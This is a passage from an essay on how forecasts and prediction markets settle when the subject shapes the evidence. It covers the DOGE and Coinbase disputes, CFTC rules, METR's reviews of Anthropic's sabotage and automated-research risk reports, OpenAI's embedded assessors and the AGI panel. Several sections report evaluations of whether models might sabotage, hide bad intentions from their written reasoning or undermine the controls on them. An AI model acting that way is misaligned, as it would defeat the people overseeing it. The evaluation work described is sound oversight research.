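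One market was on whether the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March. Its rules named a website, doge-tracker.com, as the resolution source. The site showed more than $3 billion in cuts, but according to Protos, that total was based on false claims by DOGE itself.

The website named in this market repeated the subject's own figures, although it looked independent. The wording was clear and the source was available on time, so neither a better definition nor a later cutoff would have fixed the problem. In the model from the first section, the false-report rate was high, and a trader who correctly disbelieved the claims could still have lost money by betting on No.

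### The Coinbase earnings call

In the Strategy and DOGE markets, the subject influenced the evidence, but Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, made the event itself happen. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had been betting on which words people would say during the company's quarterly earnings call on October 30, 2025. At the end of the call, Armstrong read out a list: "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3."

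Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) puts the size of the betting market at $84,000. Such bets, known as mention markets, can lead to disputes about what counts as a mention. Armstrong's list was much less ambiguous than UMA's example of a typical dispute, which is whether Donald Trump has mentioned "The Wall" if he talks about a picture on his wall.

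There is a reasonable defense of what he did. The question was which words people would say on the call, and he said them in public. He didn't falsify a record or withhold a document. The sum was trivial for a company of Coinbase's size, and a joke at the end of a call is very different from a secret scheme to profit.

Someone who had studied Coinbase's plans carefully and bet that "Web3" would not be mentioned lost money because Armstrong knew about the bet and said the word. Armstrong did this for fun, but an executive with a hidden position could do it for profit, with almost no effort and little risk of looking suspicious.

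The call also shows that control over an event can become harmful when the event is trivial to bring about. Predicting whether a parcel company will buy electric vans is useful because the company has to spend money on them, and its decision affects its customers and air quality. Saying "staking" takes no money and almost no effort. Before the call, investors might have taken a high price for that word as a sign that Coinbase was likely to discuss its staking business. Once Armstrong had read the word from a list, they could learn from a Yes result only that he had seen the bets.

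Chakraborty and Das' model of two traders who influence the outcome, described earlier, predicts a related result: a final price that is perfectly accurate but nearly useless. Armstrong didn't need to trade for this to happen, only to see the market and want to react to it.

### The CFTC's guidance in March 2026

US law requires registered exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. In March 2026, CFTC staff issued an advisory on how this requirement applies to prediction markets. Morgan Lewis' *CFTC and Division of Market Oversight Issue Two Releases on Prediction Markets* (2026) quotes the advisory's warning about contracts that settle on "the action of a single individual or a small group of individuals." The examples come from sports and include injuries to one player and referees' decisions.

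Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* says the principles also apply to other event contracts. A market on what one chief executive says is an obvious candidate. Mondaq also notes that the advisory created no new legal obligations. It told exchanges which contracts might attract attention under the existing rules.

Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* quotes another part of the law, a definition that covers events "beyond the control of the parties" to a contract. The parties are the traders, so Armstrong's control over which words he said would matter under this definition only if he had also placed a bet. The CFTC also regulates many event contracts as swaps, and the part of the swap definition that covers events doesn't mention control.

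### The June proposal and the rules in late 2026

In June 2026, the CFTC proposed rules for deciding when an event contract is contrary to the public interest. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) says that a contract is more likely to be contrary to the public interest if insight into the event is highly concentrated, for example "in a single individual," and the relevant information is necessarily hidden from the public. Its examples are where a military attack will take place and which calls a referee will make in a particular game.

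The CFTC reasons that ordinary traders have no basis for an informed opinion about such events, while the people who know the answer usually can't trade on it legally, so the price reflects little knowledge. The proposal also favors contracts that settle on clear, objective and publicly verifiable criteria, and exchanges with suitable procedures for disputes, though no single factor would be decisive.

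These tests would apply only to contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. A contract involves one of these activities if an event in that activity determines how the contract settles. For instance, a bet on touchdowns in a football game involves gaming, but a bet on attendance at the same game doesn't.

Markets on Strategy's bitcoin sale and Coinbase's earnings call would fall outside these categories. So would a market on a parcel company's vans, even though only a few managers know the true figure. Such markets are still subject to the older requirement that a contract not be readily susceptible to manipulation, and to the laws against fraud and insider trading.

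If a contract in strong demand is banned, traders may move to offshore platforms with less supervision, and the CFTC also treats this in its proposal as a reason not to ban it. The Strategy dispute took place on such a platform.

On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a final version of the rule. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the rule keeps the narrow definition of when a contract involves a listed activity, and requires a public-interest review of such contracts instead of banning them automatically. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, so not before February 2027. The day before the approval, the agency proposed separate limits on advertising, undisclosed promotion by influencers and the use of credit cards to fund accounts.

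A less prominent rule may do more about people who can influence a resolution. In June, the CFTC proposed requiring exchanges to collect traders' employers and occupations (Breen, *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*). The final data reporting rule, approved in November, requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). An exchange that knows where its customers work can check whether someone betting on a company's annual report also helps to write it, but not whether the report is true.

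The reporting rule applies to registered exchanges, while Polymarket's international platform still relies on UMA. In early December 2026, UMA's token holders were about to settle another dispute, over wallets thought to belong to bitcoin's unidentified creator, Satoshi Nakamoto. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reports that challengers had rejected two proposed Yes answers. The blockchain publicly records any activity in those wallets, but under the market's rules a private company, Arkham, identifies which wallets are Nakamoto's.

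## Outside reviewers inside AI companies

UMA's voters have to work from public evidence, but some AI companies now let outside reviewers see evidence that the public can't. METR, whose time horizons the 2026 forecasting survey relies on, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In November 2026, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how fast Anthropic's research was moving.

In a risk report, a company's staff choose the evidence and argue that their models are safe enough. In an outside review, another organization judges whether that evidence supports the argument. A reviewer can therefore accept a conclusion and still reject the case for it. With enough access, it can also make its own estimate from the company's data. The parcel company's equivalents are publishing an annual report, letting someone read the van register, and letting someone into the depots to count.

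### What a reviewer needs from the company

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in detail how such a review works. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own against the company's wishes. METR agreed, but it needed Anthropic's help at every step of the review.

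Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its own teams, and sample data from its tests. METR sent a checklist of assumptions for the company to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, but METR interviewed only one person before it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

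Publication also depended on Anthropic. METR had a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic, so the company read the review before it came out. Anthropic changed nothing, but METR couldn't publish the answers to its checklist.

The review led Anthropic to correct a mistake. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because such pressure could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of that reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, and the company apparently hadn't looked closely until METR asked.

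### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

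METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Several of the objections concern the survey:

- The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. METR suggested adding an option below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.
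- The survey opened by telling employees that it was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The table with the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see." METR thought this wording might nudge people toward answers that made the model look less capable.
- Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.
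- METR doubted that people can judge such things accurately, based on its own randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. It was especially skeptical of people's guesses about the limits of a model they had barely used.

The follow-ups could bias the result even if nobody felt any pressure. Some employees may have misread the question and answered too high, and others too low. Anthropic contacted only those with high answers, so its corrections could only make the model look weaker. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure.

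Anthropic had also written that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of them never directly answered the question. METR treated this as a significant problem in its original review but dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR also raised an objection that mattered more later in the year. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but METR pointed out that progress could accelerate dramatically without full automation. For example, AI might write all the code and run all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

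METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

The review was also slow compared with the pace of the technology. METR began on March 6 and delivered the final versions on April 27. In April, Anthropic introduced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covers.

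### Has the pace doubled?

By the summer, the claim in dispute had changed from whether AI could replace researchers to how much it was accelerating them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the threshold in the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July. The company has to "observe or expect" progress in its models' capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling also has to be plausibly due to AI, and not to more computing power or other inputs. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in its investigation of Anthropic.)

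Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering events up to July 15, and concluded that the pace had not yet doubled. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company added that it was less confident than before because its best internal benchmarks were struggling to keep up with its models.

METR also received a private version, in which Anthropic sounded less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In public, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. In private, its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

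The public sentence may have been literally true, but a reader would probably have imagined a factor of 1.3 or 1.5, not 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

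METR published its own estimate the same day. Its staff had been at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But they wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine benchmark scores:

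| Method | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

If the interval in the first row is read as a range of probable values, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is at least 2, so the index alone isn't enough to establish whether the pace has doubled. The lower figure in the last row could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. It could also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

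METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Whether that meets the second condition depends on how strictly one reads it. METR's baseline may also differ from the one in Anthropic's policy, because AI was probably already helping somewhat by 2025. The same progress would be a larger multiple of the pace in an earlier, slower period.

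Outsiders couldn't have produced this estimate from released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one could interpret the public models as showing steady progress apart from a single jump. That interpretation is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

### Reporting a crossing and crossing

In early November, just before METR published, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, the company announced in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

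Three forecast questions that look almost identical would have come out differently:

| Question | By October 31 | By November 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Will Anthropic report that it has met the threshold? | No | Yes |
| Will Anthropic have met the threshold? | Disputed | Yes, by its own account |
| Will the observed pace have doubled? | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Anyone can settle the question in the top row by reading Anthropic's filings. The question suits an investor or a regulator who wants to know when the company will take a formal step. But a forecaster who studied the technology and concluded in August that the pace had doubled would have lost points on an October deadline, even if METR's suspicion about July is right.

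The middle question is harder than it looks because Anthropic meets the threshold if it "expects" a doubling, which makes part of the event a belief inside the company. If its researchers already expected a doubling in September, Anthropic arguably crossed the threshold then, whatever the benchmarks showed and whether or not anyone announced it. It is also unclear whose expectation counts. On November 6, four days before Anthropic agreed, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

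The same word makes the company's announcement weaker evidence of what has already happened. Suppose a forecaster in August thinks there is a 50% chance that the observed pace will double by year-end. If it does, Anthropic has a 60% chance of reporting that it met the threshold. If it doesn't, the company still has a 30% chance of reporting that it met the threshold, based on its expectations. The chance of an announcement is then 45%, and an announcement raises the probability of an observed doubling only from 50% to 67%. In the first section's model, the false-report rate is 30%, even though the company never says anything untrue.

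Anthropic changed "may imminently meet" to "met" five days after METR's report. METR's criticism may have contributed, though Anthropic gave a different reason. The share sale could also have affected the wording, since Anthropic could have had reason to announce early if it feared lawsuits over the filing or wanted to attract investors who like rapid progress.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that such thresholds bind companies. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that a company whose model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will modify the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects companies to take precautions with an obviously risky model that technically stays below the line. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met before it had observed a doubling, which doesn't fit the first prediction well. But the company had reworded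 the threshold that summer, just as OpenAI had changed its risk categories in 2025.

### Earlier reviews and what METR could see

METR's reviews of Anthropic were more favorable in October 2025 and March 2026. In March, METR reviewed a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company or its customers, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting arguments weak. It also noted minor misbehavior that Anthropic's tests had missed, which suggested they might have missed more.

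METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is based on an unredacted copy of that report. METR also saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

| METR's review | Topic | Non-public evidence | View of Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal critique, checklist answers, one interview | Agreed, with mostly minor objections |
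| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers | Agreed, but found several arguments weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, some monitoring results | Agreed on the risk, but found the evidence inadequate |
| November 2026 | Automated research by the July models | Private report, extensive internal data, about 15 interviews | Agreed that the risk was low, but not that the threshold was clearly unmet |

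The reviews cover different topics and models, so comparing them doesn't establish that METR becomes more critical as it sees more. The May review was harsher than the March one mostly because a survey of 16 people is weak evidence, and METR's access was not noticeably better. In all four reviews METR accepted that the danger was low, so a forecaster who cared only about that conclusion would have learned little from the disagreements.

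Access clearly mattered in November, since someone with only the public August report could not have known that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two. But an attentive outsider could have found part of the problem with the February survey, because Anthropic had disclosed the five higher answers in its technical report on the model.

METR also relied on public experience in both March and May. It would have been less confident in its conclusions about sabotage if people hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. There is no such evidence for a model that never leaves the company. The August report covers one called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily and which, according to Mowshowitz, the company intends to keep for internal use. Reviewers of such models have to depend more on the company, and the public has less evidence.

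### Why companies redact

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In October, it had given more general reasons for secrecy, saying that some information could help malicious people and that some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It had given similar reasons in 2025, when METR judged the redactions small and reasonable on balance.

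The argument about other developers is plausible. If Anthropic has found ways to make AI do more of its research, publishing the evidence could teach rivals to do the same, and the whole industry might speed up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so a reader can't tell how much each motive contributed.

This reason for secrecy gives Anthropic more to hide when its methods are more effective, so the published case for a large acceleration may look weakest when the acceleration is greatest. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, though METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

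Outside reviews of AI companies can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk of AI agents acting without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it identified in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

A forecasting site can still use METR's verdict by naming METR as a question's resolution source. But outsiders can't check the reasoning behind it, so forecasters place in METR some of the trust they would have placed in Anthropic.

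### Terms of access at Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members what it calls employee-like access. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangement to the way banking regulators station examiners inside large banks.

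Anthropic gave up the right to veto what METR publishes. It can still require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

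These terms clearly improve on the earlier ones. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review of the August report's section on misalignment. It had agreed to do the review under the old rules. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but made no redactions.

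The November assessment matches neither set of terms exactly. METR had unusually deep access, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just a few categories. METR had started the work two months before the new terms came out, which may explain the difference. The amount of evidence Anthropic removes from METR's next assessment will be a better test of the narrow categories.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The company's protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

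The assignments are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

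NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the program much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomes the program and thinks highly of the four assessors. A question on whether OpenAI would admit outside evaluators in 2026 should resolve Yes, but one on whether it would give them employee-level access should probably resolve No as things stand.

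### Who chooses and who pays

Both companies choose their own reviewers. In the Gujarat trial, by contrast, researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also ask for a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it didn't request one for the August report.

METR is funded by donations and avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by not taking Anthropic's money. It accepted no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Under Anthropic's own criteria, independent evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

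Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR fails a reasonable test of independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

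Gyges wrote this in September, before METR publicly contradicted the August report. That contradiction is some evidence that friendships don't prevent METR from criticizing the company. It doesn't address the point about authority, because a reviewer that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be selective about what it criticizes, even if nobody pays it. But revoking METR's access would now attract attention, which gives METR some protection.

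### Auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31.

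The companies will presumably choose and pay the auditors they hire, as the factories did in Gujarat before the trial. The fee gives an auditor a reason to be lenient that METR doesn't have, though it doesn't make the auditor dishonest.

The timetable is also awkward because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the December deadline for hiring auditors. A company could meet that deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who doesn't yet know what standards to apply.

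The wording also leaves open whether existing reviewers count. Anthropic describes the pledge as covering "auditors or evaluators," and OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of keeping its commitments under the accord. If existing reviewers count, both companies may already have met the requirement when the December deadline was set. To find out whether an auditor will have examined a company's safety practices by then, a question writer would need to ask about a completed examination and specify who may redact the results.

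## Ways to settle a forecast without relying on its subject

The easiest way to limit a subject's influence over a forecast is to reword the question, for example by asking about a completed examination instead of a signed contract. But rewording can't create evidence. That requires someone other than the subject to measure or judge what happened, or laws that make the subject's own reports more reliable.

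| Method | Control that the subject loses | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better wording | Timing, and later changes to the definition | A longer wait for results | Only the subject has the evidence |
| Outside measurement | Measurement | Equipment and access | People disagree about how to measure the event |
| A panel of experts | Interpretation of the rules | Experts' time | An interested party picks the panel or abolishes it |
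| Raters paid by comparing their answers | The choice of checker | Payments to the raters | The raters all rely on the subject's statement |
| Legal duties | Some silence and some false statements | Enforcement | Penalties are small, or reports stay confidential |

Automatic monitors in China and randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat made the figures more accurate, but in both places the authorities could require measurements. A forecasting site has no such power, so it has to start with the wording of its questions.

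### Rules for wording a question

- Say whether the date of the event or the date of its confirmation counts. One such sentence would have prevented most of the argument about Strategy's bitcoin.
- Accept evidence for some time after the deadline. The parcel company in the first section confirms 70% of its successes by the deadline and 90% eventually. If it confirms 85% within six months, waiting that long raises the best forecast from 44% to 53%, which is closer to the true 60%. But forecasters have to wait longer for their points or money. The site should also stop taking forecasts at the deadline, or people will hold back until the report comes out.
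- Copy the definition into the question. A link to the company's policy isn't enough, because the company can edit the page.
- Name a second source, and check where it gets its figures. The website in the DOGE market would have failed this check.
- Say what happens if the subject stays silent or stops publishing the measure.

The hardest rule to write is the one for cases where the subject reports nothing, because settling them as No and annulling them can both distort the record. A site could instead settle these cases at a percentage fixed in advance. For the climate targets that disappeared, 37% would have been reasonable, since that was the success rate among the targets that Jiang and colleagues could check.

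This keeps the average realistic, but it doesn't reward anyone for understanding a particular secretive company. If a forecaster is certain that a company will stay silent, their best forecast is 37%, whatever else they know. The site also needs a good estimate of the percentage, and nobody had one for climate targets until the researchers checked.

### Three questions, rewritten

The bitcoin question could have read: "Will Strategy sell any bitcoin between May 1 and May 31, 2026? A sale made in that period counts even if it becomes known later. Company filings and credible news reports published by August 31 count as evidence. If none of them shows a sale, the question resolves No."

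Strategy's filing of June 1 would have settled this version as a Yes within a day. The August cutoff leaves time for a quarterly report, in case the company mentions a sale only there, but a No would tie up traders' money for three months. The answer still depends on Strategy, because the blockchain shows transfers but not whether they were sales. However, a listed company that misstates its holdings risks lawsuits, so it would have trouble hiding a sale for long.

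The persuasion question works better as two questions. One is about the report: "Will OpenAI publish a pre-mitigation rating of High or above for persuasion by December 31, 2025, under its 2023 framework? If OpenAI drops the category first, the question resolves No." This version would have resolved No instead of being annulled. The median forecast of 40% would have scored 0.16, and the average over the four questions about OpenAI's ratings would have improved from 0.26 to 0.23, slightly better than always answering 50%.

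The other question is about the ability: "Will any model that OpenAI releases by December 31, 2025 meet the 2023 definition of High for persuasion, in the judgment of three named researchers who report by June 30, 2026?" The researchers could test a released model without OpenAI's help. But they couldn't test the version OpenAI rated, which had no safeguards, or a model that OpenAI never released. So the original question can't be settled without the company, however it is worded.

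Suppose a company had 100,000 tons of Scope 1 emissions in 2015 and promised to cut them by 24% by 2020. The question could be: "Will the company's Scope 1 emissions in 2020 be 76,000 tons or less, counting only the businesses it owned in 2015? Any total that the company publishes or files with a government by the end of 2022 counts, even if the company doesn't mention the target. If there is no such total, the site will annul the question and list it as annulled."

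With this wording, a company can't avoid a result by ceasing to mention its target. If forecasters had asked such questions about all the companies that Jiang and colleagues studied, the 117 companies that dropped a target but still published their total emissions would have had a result. The share of targets with a result would have risen from 69% to 80%, and the success rate among them would have fallen from 88% to 81%.

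Of the three questions, this one depends most on the subject. Companies usually supply the emissions figures in a government database, so the database isn't an independent source. Freezing the boundary adds to the problem, because only the company can separate out the emissions of businesses it bought later. Counting everything the company owned in 2020 would make the question easier to settle, but buying a rival could then look like a failure to cut emissions.

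### The panel that was to verify OpenAI's AGI

A panel of experts can settle disputes that a forecast's wording doesn't cover, such as whether a plug-in hybrid is electric. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to have one decide whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work.

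Microsoft and OpenAI needed a decision on whether AGI had been reached because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end when it was. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces this provision to the companies' first agreement in 2019 and cites a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement had defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Somebody would still have had to judge how much a system could earn, though this definition sounds more objective than the one in OpenAI's charter.

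On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by the company. Microsoft (2026) announced different terms on April 27, 2026:

| Subject of the agreement | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
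| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) conclude that the AGI clause is gone. They are probably right, though the April announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, and some doubt remains because it doesn't cover research methods. In February, the companies still said that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged.

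The panel was sensible in one respect, because it would have checked the claim that OpenAI had a financial reason to make falsely. Verification would have ended OpenAI's payments. The investor in Townsend's model chooses which reports to audit on the same basis.

But the announced terms gave the panel a role only after OpenAI declared AGI, so the company still controlled whether and when to declare it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that OpenAI builds AGI by some date, and that it has an 80% chance of declaring AGI if it has built it and a 20% chance if it hasn't. A declaration alone would then be right 63% of the time. With a panel that accepts every true declaration and rejects nine out of ten false ones, a verified declaration would be right 94% of the time. The panel would make little difference when there was no verified declaration. The chance that OpenAI had built AGI would then be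 8%, compared with 10% if there were no panel and OpenAI had declared nothing.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* criticized the plan soon after the October announcement because the companies had not published a clear definition of AGI, the panel's criteria or a list of its members. A forecasting question such as "Will the expert panel verify AGI by 2030?" would probably also have lost its resolution source after six months because the two companies renegotiated their contract.

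### Paying raters when nobody knows the answer

Panel members also need a reason to be honest, especially if nobody will ever learn the right answer. Paying them to agree with one another doesn't give them one. Suppose half of the parcel company's depots take good precautions against battery fires and half take poor ones. An inspector approves a good depot 85% of the time and a poor one 45% of the time. When an inspector disapproves of a depot, there is still a 54% chance that the next inspector will approve it. If her pay depends on giving the same verdict, her best choice is to approve the depot anyway.

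These probabilities come from an example about product reviews by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Their solution, called peer prediction, treats a rater's verdict as a forecast of someone else's. If the inspector passes the depot, the organizer calculates a 71% chance that the next inspector will pass it too. If she fails it, the organizer calculates a 54% chance that the next inspector will pass it. The organizer then scores that forecast against the next inspector's verdict. With the Brier score, her expected results are:

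| Her real opinion | If she passes the depot | If she fails the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | 0.205 | 0.236 |
| Disapproves | 0.280 | 0.249 |

Lower scores are better, so she does best by being honest in both cases, provided she expects the next inspector to be honest too. She doesn't have to do the calculations herself, but she must trust the organizer to do them correctly. The organizer needs to know how often inspectors approve good depots and how often they approve poor ones, perhaps from earlier inspections.

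The inspectors could get better scores by not inspecting at all. If both pass every depot, each scores 0.083, compared with an average of 0.220 for honest work (lower is better). Neither would gain by inspecting honestly while the other did not.

### Arbiters who hold bets

A market can bar people from judging questions they have a stake in, but only if it knows who owns each account. The UMA vote shows how hard that is to know when traders can use anonymous wallets. In *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016) assume that nobody can tell which trades an arbiter has made, and try to make honesty more profitable than cheating.

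In their design, each share pays $1 multiplied by the fraction of arbiters who vote Yes, so with ten arbiters, one vote can change its value by only 10 cents. Trading fees pay for a version of peer prediction, which rewards an arbiter if her vote matches that of another randomly chosen arbiter.

Suppose an arbiter owns 1,000 Yes shares but has seen evidence that the answer is No. Voting Yes would make her shares worth $100 more. If the question is clear, she might expect a 90% chance that the other arbiter has also seen evidence for No. If she is paid $125 when their votes match, an honest vote earns her $112.50 on average. A dishonest vote earns the same total, with an average of $12.50 from matching and $100 from the shares. A match therefore has to pay more than $125 to make honesty the better choice.

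If the question is so vague that the arbiter sees only a 60% chance that the other has seen the same thing, the payment has to exceed $500. Clearer wording therefore lowers the payment needed to keep arbiters honest. Freeman and colleagues estimate that fees of about 5% would be enough for realistic markets. For a perfectly clear question, a lower fee could cover payments to arbiters who each account for up to 2% of the market's total spending, if everyone trades only once. They also suggest assigning arbiters after trading ends, so that nobody can buy shares in a market knowing they will judge it.

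Their design still leaves a gap between the event and the report, because traders are now explicitly betting on how arbiters will vote. The honest outcome also depends on arbiters expecting one another to be honest. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that arbiters might earn more by coordinating on uninformative votes, as the inspectors could by passing every depot.

### Markets that settle themselves

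*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that settles forecasts without separate arbiters. Forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. The market uses the last forecast in place of the true answer, because the person who made it has seen everyone else's.

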